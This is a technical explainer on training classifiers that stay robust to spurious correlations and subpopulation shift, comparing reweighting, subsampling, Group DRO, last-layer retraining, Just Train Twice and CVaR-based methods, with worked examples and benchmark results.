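A linear classifier computes a score $\theta\cdot x$ and predicts the label $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ from its sign. Its logistic loss on an example is $\log(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot x})$. The training data are linearly separable if some $\theta$ classifies every example correctly. No finite $\theta$ then minimises the loss, because doubling any $\theta$ that separates the data lowers it. Training therefore keeps making $\theta$ longer, but the predictions depend only on its direction. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves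 that gradient descent turns this direction towards the maximum-margin separator, the boundary whose nearest training example is as far away as possible.

To see what happens to weights, write $\theta=Ru$, where $u$ has length one, and let $m_i=y_i\,u\cdot x_i$ be the distance of example $i$ from the boundary. For large $R$, the loss on an example with weight $w_i$ is approximately

$$w_i\,e^{-Rm_i}=\exp\!\Big[-R\Big(m_i-\frac{\log w_i}{R}\Big)\Big].$$

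A weight thus has the same effect as moving the example by $\log w_i/R$, which shrinks to zero as $R$ grows. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) formally described how this effect fades for weighted losses in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

A made-up example has the nearest landbird at position 0 on a line and the nearest waterbird at position 1. The score is $k(x-b)$, where $b$ is the boundary and $k$ its steepness. If the waterbird has weight $w$, the best boundary for a given large $k$ is about

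$$b=\frac12-\frac{\log w}{2k}.$$

With $w=21.4$, the balancing weight for waterbirds on land, the boundary is at 0.35 when $k=10$ and at 0.485 when $k=100$. Training keeps increasing $k$, so the boundary moves toward 0.5, where it would be without weights.

This drift is slow because the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the length of $\theta$ grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. Early stopping ends training while the weights still affect the boundary. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss, keeps $\theta$ short and so preserves some of the weights' effect however long training runs.

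### Evidence from networks

Neural networks are not linear, but large ones usually separate their training data too. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights fades in the same way. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256, for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Early on, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. When only the random starting point differed, 78% agreed. The 82% figure compares majority votes over nine starting points, which removes some noise, but the weights evidently had little effect.

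The true rule for cats and dogs is the same under any weights, so perhaps weights should not matter here. Byrd and Lipton therefore flipped 5% of the training labels, which makes the best prediction depend on the weights in principle. The network memorised the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect.

The L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, as expected, since it does not limit the size of the parameters. Networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values passed between layers, also remained sensitive to the weights, but Byrd and Lipton could only speculate about why. They object that regularisation is an awkward control. A practitioner derives the weights from group shares, but the strength of their effect then depends on a penalty unrelated to those shares.

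Many practical training runs end before the effect of the weights fades. People usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four epochs, but on a paraphrase task its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle under the more extreme weights.

### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so a theorem about fixed weights does not cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers changing weights as well. It defines generalised reweighting as any method that, at each step $t$, reduces a weighted loss $\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$ whose weights add up to one. This includes both fixed importance weights and Group DRO.

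Their simplest theorem is about linear regression with squared loss. It assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many parameters as examples. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\big)\,x_i.$$

Every step adds some combination of the training inputs to $\theta$. Exactly one of the points that training can reach this way from its starting value fits every label. Any weights that bring the training error to zero therefore lead to that point, even if they change at every step.

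Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide fully connected networks with squared loss, provided that the learning rate is small and each weight settles at a positive value. As the width grows, the predictions of the reweighted network and the ERM network become identical on every test input. With a weak L2 penalty, the predictions remain close. If the regularised network's training error falls below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ERM by order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The weights can therefore have much effect only if the penalty makes the training fit noticeably worse. For logistic loss, their results cover linear classifiers without a penalty, but they cover wide networks only with a penalty.

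The main weakness of this theory is that it assumes networks so wide that their features hardly change during training, whereas ordinary networks learn features. It also excludes early stopping, which people sometimes use in practice. The theorems give a reason why reweighting may fail, but they don't prove that it will fail for a particular network.

Zhai and colleagues also discuss replacing the loss. The effect of the weights fades because the logistic loss falls exponentially with the score. If the loss instead falls like $1/(\text{score})^a$, then $k$ cancels out of the trade-off between the two birds in the example above, and the boundary settles where $\big((1-b)/b\big)^{a+1}=w$. With $a=1$ and $w=21.4$ this gives $b=0.18$, however long training continues. Another option is to multiply the scores by a different factor for each group, which gives small groups a larger margin. Adding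 a constant to the scores changes the path of training but not where it ends.

### Regularisation and weights work together

Sagawa and colleagues had run into the problem in 2019. With standard settings, ERM and Group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group, and they had nearly the same worst-group test accuracy on two of three datasets. The researchers then strengthened regularisation in two ways. They raised the L2 coefficient from 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and to 0.1 for CelebA, and in separate runs they stopped training after a few epochs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

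| | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On the image datasets, regularisation alone made ERM much less accurate on the worst group. A regularised network can no longer fit every example, so it has to trade off errors between groups, and the weights determine which groups benefit. ERM minimises the average loss, which is lowest when the errors fall on the small groups. With the strong penalty, ERM classified only 35.7% of the training images correctly in its worst Waterbirds group, while Group DRO reached 97.5%.

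Group DRO's 17-point lead on Waterbirds under standard settings does not fit the limiting theory, since both networks had fitted every training image. However, these networks used batch normalisation and a small L2 penalty, and no real training run reaches the limit. Sagawa and colleagues found that a larger L2 penalty did not help on MultiNLI, so of the two methods, only early stopping worked on all three datasets.

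### Subsampling changes the separator

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) distinguishes three ways of balancing a dataset. Upweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples. Upsampling draws them more often, which has the same effect on average. Subsampling discards examples from the larger sets until all are the same size. Only subsampling can change the maximum-margin separator, because the other two methods keep every example.

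Suppose the landbirds in the earlier example are at 0, −1 and −2, and the only waterbird is at 1. The boundary approaches 0.5 under any positive weights. If subsampling keeps one landbird at random, it has a two-in-three chance of dropping the one at 0. The boundary then moves to 0 or −0.5, which leaves more room for new waterbirds. A large group tends to have more examples near the boundary because it has more examples overall, so subsampling usually shifts the boundary in favour of the small groups. Byrd and Lipton likewise found that subsampling one class changed their networks' predictions, and that reweighting the loss afterwards did not restore the balance.

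In 2021 Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of traits such as gender or religion are a spurious sign of toxicity. For each method and dataset they drew 50 random combinations of settings and ran each five times. They chose the settings and the stopping epoch by worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set. They then repeated the selection using only weakly regularised models, those with a small L2 penalty and no early stopping. One of the methods, Just Train Twice, trains a first model briefly and then gives its mistakes extra weight when training a second.

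| Method | Worst-group accuracy, average of four datasets | Worst-group accuracy, MultiNLI | Drop in the average under weak regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5% | 67.6% | 9.4 points |
| Just Train Twice | 74.1% | 67.5% | 9.9 points |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 68.0% | 6.5 points |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 64.9% | 8.5 points |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 69.6% | 12.0 points |
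| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 68.9% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 78.0% | 10.3 points |

With weak regularisation, the averages become 64.1% for ERM, 66.4% for group reweighting, 70.2% for Group DRO and 77.3% for group subsampling. Group reweighting thus loses more than half of its advantage over ERM, as the theory suggests, while group subsampling is almost unaffected. ERM also drops by 9.4 points, so part of the benefit of regularisation does not depend on the weights. Idrissi and colleagues chose the amount of regularisation by worst-group accuracy, which is why it helped ERM here but harmed it in the results of Sagawa and colleagues.

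The best settings for Waterbirds show the same pattern. Group reweighting did best with an L2 coefficient of 1 and about 3 epochs of training, while group subsampling did best with a coefficient of 0.01 and about 175 epochs. Idrissi and colleagues point out that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. An epoch of 4,795 group-balanced draws takes about 1,200 images from each Waterbirds group. Each of the 56 waterbirds on land then appears about 21 times, but only 29% of the landbirds on land appear. After three epochs, 64% of those landbirds have appeared at least once.

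Subsampling is also fast, taking a median of 5 minutes per epoch compared with 39 for Group DRO. But it needs group labels to work well. Subsampling by class did worse than ERM on three of the four datasets, possibly because discarding examples without regard to group can remove most of a rare group.

### Why Group DRO wins on MultiNLI

Group DRO ranks first because of its result on MultiNLI, where it beat the next best method by 8.4 points. On the other three datasets, Group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%, while group subsampling averages 82.2%.

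Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI because the spurious feature affects only a small part of the data. Negation words appear in about 7% of the training pairs, and a model needs other evidence to classify the rest. Balancing gives the three groups with negation half the total weight. Subsampling all six groups to the size of the smallest leaves 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs. Either way, the model learns less about pairs without negation. Group DRO raises a group's weight only while its loss is relatively high, so it can correct a mild spurious correlation with less extreme weights than balancing uses.

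The result looks reliable, since Group DRO also beat balancing by 13 points on these data in the 2019 experiments. The explanation is untested, but it fits the argument that the best weights lie between plain ERM and full balance when data are scarce.

### Retraining the last layer

Subsampling throws away images that could have taught the network what birds look like. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) avoid this waste by learning features from all the data and balancing only the data for the final step. The last layer of a network is a linear classifier applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces this layer as follows:

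1. Train the whole network by ERM on all the training data, ignoring the groups.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the others, and compute the features of held-out examples that have group labels.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from each of the others. For the Waterbirds validation set this gives four groups of 133, or 532 images.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these features with an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Tune the strength of the penalty by splitting the held-out data in half, then refit on all of it.
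5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the coefficients.

The penalty matters because the image network supplies 2,048 features for only 532 examples, so the data are almost certainly separable again. The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Kirichenko and colleagues report.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
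| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

The comparison with Group DRO is somewhat uneven. Deep feature reweighting does not need group labels on the training set, but it trains on the group-labelled validation data, which Group DRO uses only for tuning. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set, so some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from the extra examples. Kirichenko and colleagues argue, sensibly, that anyone who has group-labelled validation data should train on them. Compared with another method that does so, deep feature reweighting was better on two datasets and worse on two.

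Retraining the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the intended feature. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with an easy spurious feature in the top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and a harder intended feature in the bottom half. When the top half predicted the label perfectly in training, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Retraining the last layer then gave high accuracy when the bottom half showed digits or clothing, but not when it showed photographs of cars and trucks. When the correlation between the top half and the label was 99% or less, retraining came close to the best achievable accuracy in every case.

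Some changes also require retraining more than the last layer. A standard image network classified 21% of images by shape when shape and texture conflicted. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

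### Later tests of last-layer retraining

In 2023 LaBonte and colleagues found that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data were a random part of the training set, with the same shortage of rare groups. This "free lunch" was puzzling because such data contain no extra information about the groups. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that ERM squeezes the training features of each class towards a single point, and that retraining on fresh features then finds a better maximum-margin separator. Their experiments on four benchmarks did not support this. The features did not seem to converge in this way within the usual number of epochs, and the last layer approached the maximum-margin separator extremely slowly.

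Retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out data had better group balance than the training data, but not when the balance was the same. Hill and colleagues conclude that class-balanced retraining, which LaBonte and colleagues had recommended as a baseline, works mainly because it partly balances the groups too. For example, blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images, but 2.9% if the blond and non-blond classes are weighted equally. On this account, the gains depend on better-balanced data, but retraining is still a way to use a small group-labelled dataset with little compute.

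It is less clear whether to balance that dataset by subsampling or by weights. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that the answer depends on $\delta=d/n$, the number of features per retraining example. When $\delta$ is well below one, the classes usually overlap, errors are unavoidable and weights do affect the result. Stromberg and colleagues model two classes as Gaussian clouds and fit them with squared loss. If the smaller class has share $r$, the weight that gives both classes the same error is

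$$w=\frac{1-r}{r}+\Big(\frac{1-r}{r}-1\Big)\frac{\delta}{2r-\delta}.$$

The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, and the second grows with the number of features. If $\delta\ge 2r$, no weight makes the errors equal.

With $r=0.2$, $\delta=0.2$ and class means four standard deviations apart, the usual weight is 4 and the formula gives 7. Solving the equations of Stromberg and colleagues gives an error on the worse class of 9.4% without weights, 9.1% after subsampling, just under 6% with a weight of 4, and 5.5% with a weight of 7. Most of the gain in this example comes from using weights at all, although they emphasise the advantage of the larger weight. Subsampling discards 60% of the data and barely reduces the error. Idrissi and colleagues found subsampling more dependable because their networks could fit the training data perfectly. Subsampling is therefore the safer choice for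 a model that can separate its training data, and weighting is better for one that cannot.

Retraining a single layer also makes more elaborate weights practical. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each example. This requires inverting a matrix whose size depends on the number of trainable parameters, which is feasible for one layer but requires a great deal of computation for a whole network.

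### An order of attempts

These results suggest an order in which to try the methods, assuming that some held-out data have group labels. At each step, recording every group's training and held-out accuracy after each epoch helps detect failure. The main sign is that worst-group accuracy reaches 100% on the training data while falling on the held-out data. The model is then memorising its rare examples, and any weights on them are losing their effect.

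1. Train by ERM, and keep the epoch with the best held-out worst-group accuracy. If the failure sign appears early and even the best epoch is poor, move on.
2. Subsample the groups to equal size. Idrissi and colleagues recommend starting here because it is fast and needs little tuning. A training accuracy of 100% is normal with so few examples and does no harm while the held-out figure stays level. If the held-out figure falls or ends up below that of ERM, subsampling has probably removed too much data.
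3. Retrain the last layer of the ERM network on group-balanced held-out data, keeping some aside for checking. If the new layer fits its own examples perfectly while accuracy on the reserved ones falls, strengthen the penalty or collect more examples of the rare groups. If it cannot fit even its own rare examples, the features probably lack the necessary information, so try features from earlier layers or train the whole network.
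4. Train the whole network with group weights, a strong L2 penalty and early stopping. If the failure sign appears, go back to an earlier epoch or raise the penalty until training accuracy stays clearly below 100%.
5. Use Group DRO with the same regularisation, and try it sooner if the spurious feature occurs in only a small part of the data, as in MultiNLI. The failure sign and the response are the same as for group weights. If a larger L2 penalty does not help, rely on early stopping.

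## Groups that are unlabelled, badly drawn or missing

Group labels cost money. For example, someone has to read every online comment to group the comments by the identities they mention. If the training set has no group labels, a practitioner can look for the neglected examples among those the network gets wrong.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, propose a method with two rounds of training:

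1. Train a network by ERM for a limited number of epochs $T$.
2. Collect its error set, which contains every training example that the network misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set in which each example from the error set appears $\lambda$ times and every other example appears once.
4. Train a second network by ERM on the new set. This is the final model.

The method assumes that a network learns an easy spurious rule first, so that its early mistakes come mainly from groups where the rule fails. If the first round runs long enough, the network fits all the training images and the error set is empty. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the length of the first round, $T$, was between 40 and 60 epochs, and lower when it was shorter or longer.

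Liu and colleagues checked the assumption using group labels that they had not used in training. The Waterbirds error set contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up 19.1% of the error set but 1.2% of the training data. The first three columns of figures below follow from the rates they report, and the last assumes $\lambda=50$ for illustration.

| Group | Training images | Images in the error set | Share of the error set | Share of the new training set |
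|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19% | 14% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 27% | 20% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 53% | 44% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 1% | 21% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, where the background rule works. Liu and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance, since waterbirds are the rarer class. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

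The group proportions in the table may explain this. In the original data, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. In the new training set the figures are 68% and 40%, so the background predicts the type of bird much less reliably. Without the extra waterbirds on water, only 23% of the images with a water background would show waterbirds, and water would become a sign of a landbird. The mix of groups matters more than the exact images. When Liu and colleagues swapped each example in the error set for a random one from the same group, accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

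The assumption held less well on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and 2.2% of the error set, so the early mistakes did little to identify the group. The gain in worst-group accuracy was also smallest on that dataset. Learning from Failure, listed in the table, is an earlier method that trains a deliberately biased network alongside the final one and uses the biased network to weight the training examples.

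| Worst-group accuracy, 2021 | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. Its average accuracy was 4.2 points below the best method on each dataset. The method still needed group labels on a validation set to choose $T$, $\lambda$ and the other settings.

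Later comparisons were less favourable to Just Train Twice. In the 2021 results of Idrissi and colleagues given above, it led ERM by only 0.6 points on the same four datasets. Liu and colleagues report a lead of 16.1 points, and most of the gap between the two leads comes from their lower average for ERM, 61.3%. In the 2023 benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which supplied no group labels even for tuning, Just Train Twice averaged 60.1% over twelve datasets and ERM averaged 59.9%. The method can evidently find neglected groups, but its advantage over carefully tuned ERM is uncertain.

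### The worst fraction of examples

A more direct approach is to guard against every sufficiently large subset of the training data, whatever defines it. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. CVaR DRO trains a model to minimise it. For $n$ examples with losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\max_q\sum_{i=1}^n q_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i q_i=1,\;\;0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

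The cap on each $q_i$ prevents the maximum from putting all the weight on one example. (Here $\alpha$ is a single number that the user chooses, unlike the group shares $\alpha_g$.)

Suppose ten examples have losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 1.5 and 2.4. ERM minimises the average loss, which is 0.6 here. With $\alpha=0.2$, no example can have a weight above 1/2, so the weighted loss is largest when the last two examples have weight 1/2 each and the rest have weight 0. The CVaR is then $(1.5+2.4)/2=1.95$. With $\alpha=0.1$ it is 2.4, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the average, 0.6.

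CVaR needs no group labels, but it is an upper bound on the average training loss of every group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. A group's average loss gives each of its $n_g$ examples a weight of $1/n_g$. If $n_g\ge\alpha n$, this weight is within CVaR's cap of $1/(\alpha n)$, so the group's average loss cannot exceed the CVaR.

This guarantee is often too loose to help. In experiments by Liu and colleagues (2021), CVaR DRO improved worst-group accuracy over ERM by 17.2 points on CelebA, but by only 3.3 on Waterbirds, 3.1 on CivilComments and 0.1 on MultiNLI. The best $\alpha$ on Waterbirds was 0.2. The highest-loss fifth of that training set is 959 images, so the 56 waterbirds on land can make up at most 6% of it. On CelebA, the best $\alpha$ matched the size of the smallest group, but the highest-loss fraction contained only 13% of that group.

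The worst fraction also changes during training, because extra weight on some examples lowers their losses and others take their place. At times in the Waterbirds run, it included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. To test whether this instability does harm, Liu and colleagues made Just Train Twice behave the same way by recomputing its error set from the current model at regular intervals. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they did this every 50 epochs, 72.1% every 20 epochs and 77.1% every 10 epochs. They ran this test only on Waterbirds.

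Wrong labels are another problem. Suppose the example with a loss of 2.4 is a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird. A model that is 99% confident in the correct answer has a loss of $-\log 0.01\approx4.6$ on this example, and the loss grows with the model's confidence. Losses on correctly labelled examples, including rare ones, shrink as the model improves. Mislabelled examples therefore take up a growing share of the worst fraction, and training pushes the model to reproduce the errors. If 2% of labels are wrong and $\alpha$ is 1.2%, the share of the smallest Waterbirds group, the errors can fill the worst fraction completely. An error set has the same weakness, because a network that has learned the right rule will disagree with the wrong labels, which puts those examples in the set.

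DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), which Zhai, Dan, Kolter and Ravikumar introduced in 2021, addresses this by discarding the small fraction $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses before finding the worst of the remainder. In the ten-loss example, dropping the top tenth removes the loss of 2.4, and the next two losses average 1.1. This works if the highest losses mostly come from wrong labels, but correctly labelled, unusual examples can have high losses too. Discarding the top 1% of the Waterbirds training set removes about 48 images, which in the worst case would be most of the 56 waterbirds on land.

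### Asking annotators what is missing

People can often supply information that cannot be inferred from losses. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations*, Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang (2020) ask annotators to name unmeasured variables, which affect the label but are not among the inputs. In their example, obesity predicts heart disease in the general population. A model that learns this may fail at a rehabilitation centre with many smokers, who are often underweight but have a high risk of heart disease. Without a record of who smokes, nobody can group the patients by smoking.

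Let $c$ be the unmeasured variable. The method assumes that the label's distribution given both the input and $c$ stays the same in deployment, which is covariate shift with $c$ added to the input. Annotators see each training input with its label and write additional reasons for the outcome. A language tool turns these reasons into vectors, with similar reasons close together. The final model uses only the original inputs, so nobody has to annotate anything in deployment.

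The annotators must see the label. Suppose a patient reports no symptoms of pregnancy but is pregnant. An annotator can infer that the report was false only by also knowing that the patient is pregnant. In a simulation of this case, Srivastava and colleagues found that drawing $c$ without regard to the label did not improve robustness.

The training objective also avoids a flaw in CVaR. If each error counts as a loss of one and a model's error rate $e$ is below $\alpha$, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of examples contains all the errors and the CVaR is $e/\alpha$. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR is then the same as choosing the one with the lowest average error. Srivastava and colleagues instead average the loss over examples with similar inputs and similar explanations, then look for the worst fraction of those averages, so an isolated wrong label has little effect. This requires more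 data, because the estimate converges at a rate of $n^{-1/d}$ in $d$ dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the estimate's error takes about a thousand times as many examples.

In a 2020 experiment, a linear classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits from 4,000 images. About 10% were upside down and another 10% had a part hidden. All the test images were upside down. Annotators had to say how they thought each training image had been transformed, without a list of options.

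| Training method | Accuracy on upside-down digits |
|---|---|
| ERM | 43% |
| Two DRO methods without annotations | 41–43% |
| Annotated variables | 48% |
| Annotated variables, shuffled between images | 42% |
| True transformations | 52% |

The shuffled control shows that the gain came from the content of the annotations. The annotators had an easy task, though, since anyone can see that a digit is upside down.

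A second experiment used New York police stops, with training data mostly from Manhattan and test data all from Brooklyn. Annotations raised the accuracy of predicting whether a stop led to an arrest from 60.5% to 62%. Srivastava and colleagues also found that adding the annotators' words to the recorded observations raised the accuracy of predicting where a stop took place from 61.3% to 64.8%. But the annotators had seen whether each stop ended in an arrest, and adding that fact to the observations gave 65.9%. Much of the information about location may therefore have come from the arrest label rather than from the annotators' knowledge of the city.

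### Groups that mix opposite cases

Group reweighting can fail even with a full set of group labels if the groups are badly drawn. *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) shows that Group DRO has little effect when a group contains both examples that follow a spurious correlation and examples that break it. Group DRO can only reweight whole groups, so it raises the weight of both kinds together.

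Their two-group example is easy to restate with birds. Land and water backgrounds are equally common in each group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of waterbirds among images with a land background | 50% | 0% |
| Share of waterbirds among images with a water background | 100% | 50% |

If group 1 has weight $q$ and group 2 has weight $1-q$, waterbirds make up $q/2$ of the images with a land background and $1/2+q/2$ of those with a water background, so the difference is one half for every $q$. More weight on group 1 adds waterbirds on land, which weakens the correlation, but it also adds waterbirds on water, which offsets this. To remove the correlation, training would have to give more weight to the waterbirds on land within group 1 and the landbirds on water within group 2.

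Zhou and colleagues built such conflicts into real data by dividing the CelebA training set into two groups, one with all the blond women and the other with all 1,387 blond men. Both groups also contained dark-haired men and women. The second group has 51,523 images, so reweighting the two groups can give blond men at most 2.7% of the total weight. With the usual four groups, blond men can receive any share.

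The researchers split MultiNLI in a similar way. They tested a more natural mistake on a set of tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. They grouped the tweets by the writer's dialect of English, as predicted by a classifier, and ignored the toxicity labels. The table gives worst-group accuracies from 2021, measured on the correct groups, which combine label and attribute.

| | ERM | Group DRO, correct groups | Group DRO, mixed groups | Group-conditional DRO, mixed groups |
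|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1% | 86.1% | 42.9% | 82.9% |
| MultiNLI | 70.8% | 77.9% | 69.7% | 75.3% |
| Tweets | 34.3% | 56.0% | 35.2% | 48.4% |

With mixed groups, Group DRO did no better than ERM on MultiNLI and only slightly better on the other two datasets. Sampling the dialects at equal rates gave 26.1% on the tweets, well below ERM. A group label such as "hospital B" or "dialect X" may thus be useless against a spurious correlation unless the groups are also split by class label.

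As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues propose group-conditional DRO, which gives each example one weight for its group and another for its own loss within the group. The within-group weight works much like CVaR, except that it emphasises a smaller fraction of a larger group. With the settings used for CelebA, it emphasises roughly the highest-loss 3.4% of the first group and 7.1% of the second. These are about 3,800 and 3,600 images, and the second set is large enough to include all the blond men.

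On the tweets, the method's average accuracy was 72%, compared with about 80% for ERM. Its weights depend on individual losses, so mislabelled examples can receive too much weight, as they can with CVaR. Zhou and colleagues also chose its settings using validation data with the correct groups, which someone who cannot draw the groups would not have.

When the groups were eight clusters of similar sentences that an algorithm had found in the tweets, group DRO scored 32.8% and group-conditional DRO 45.1%, though the latter varied widely between runs. Similar sentences don't necessarily share a spurious feature, so there is little reason to expect such clusters to match the groups that matter.

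### Change inside a group

A group can have the right boundaries and still change in deployment. Subpopulation shift assumes that each group's own distribution $P_g$ stays fixed, and this is hard to verify for a group with 56 examples. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, widen the uncertainty set of Group DRO to allow for such changes:

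$$\mathcal Q=\Big\{\sum_g\beta_gQ_g:\;\;W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\varepsilon_g\text{ for every }g\Big\}.$$

The shares $\beta_g$ can take any values, as before. The distance $W_\infty$ lets each example in the group move by at most $\varepsilon_g$, measured in the features that feed the network's last layer, while its label stays the same. Jo and colleagues set $\varepsilon_g=\varepsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so examples in small groups can move further. On Waterbirds, the limit for waterbirds on land is about eight times the limit for landbirds on land. This distance allows inputs unlike any in the training set, whereas CVaR can only reweight the training examples.

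Training adds a step to the Group DRO algorithm. After drawing an example, it shifts the example's features in the direction that raises the loss fastest, limiting the shift to length $\varepsilon_g$. It then uses the loss on the shifted features to update the group's share and the model.

A linear last layer makes the effect clear. For two classes and a score $\theta\cdot z$, the worst shift moves the features $z$ straight towards the boundary:

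$$\max_{\|z'-z\|\le\varepsilon_g}\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot z'}\big)=\log\big(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot z+\varepsilon_g\|\theta\|}\big).$$

With $\theta=Ru$ as in the previous section, the exponent is $-R(m_i-\varepsilon_g)$. Unlike the effect of a fixed weight, this shift of $\varepsilon_g$ does not fade as $R$ grows, so small groups keep a wider margin however long training continues. This holds for fixed features, but a network that is still learning its features can weaken the effect by spreading them further apart.

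To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed only the smallest group between training and test:

- On Waterbirds, the training waterbirds on land were all waterfowl, and those in the test set were all seabirds.
- On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in the test.
- On coloured handwritten digits, where colour is a spurious feature, the test images of the smallest group were rotated by 90 degrees.

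The table gives worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| | Coloured digits: original | Coloured digits: shifted | CelebA: original | CelebA: shifted | Waterbirds: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 65.9% | 89.3% | 59.8% | 91.7% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 59.8% | 28.0% | 80.7% | 50.3% | 89.2% |
| Hierarchical uncertainty set | 73.6% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 72.1% | 93.7% |

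On CelebA, the shift involving glasses lowered Group DRO's score by almost 30 points and the hierarchical method's by 18. Two other methods that use group labels scored 56% and 61% on the shifted version. On Waterbirds, both Group DRO and the hierarchical method did better on the shifted version than on the original, which Jo and colleagues attribute to the mislabelled landbirds mentioned earlier. With the labels corrected, Group DRO scored 94.1% on the original version and the hierarchical method scored 95.1%, so the change from waterfowl to seabirds lowered those scores by only 2.4 and 1.4 points.

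The method protects against small movements in every direction because the direction in which the group will move is unknown. It should help most when the new examples are already close to the old ones in the network's feature space. Seabirds are probably closer to waterfowl in a pretrained network's feature space than men with glasses are to men without them, which would explain the different losses.

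### Groups with no training examples

Blond men with glasses are a missing group inside a larger one. If a whole group is missing, the coverage condition for importance weights fails, and no finite weight can make up for it. Group DRO has the same limit because its uncertainty set contains only mixtures of the training groups, which form their convex hull. Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, point out that robust training over several data sources assumes the deployment distribution is inside this hull, and that this assumption fails in many settings. A low worst-group loss in training doesn't guarantee a low loss on distributions outside the hull.

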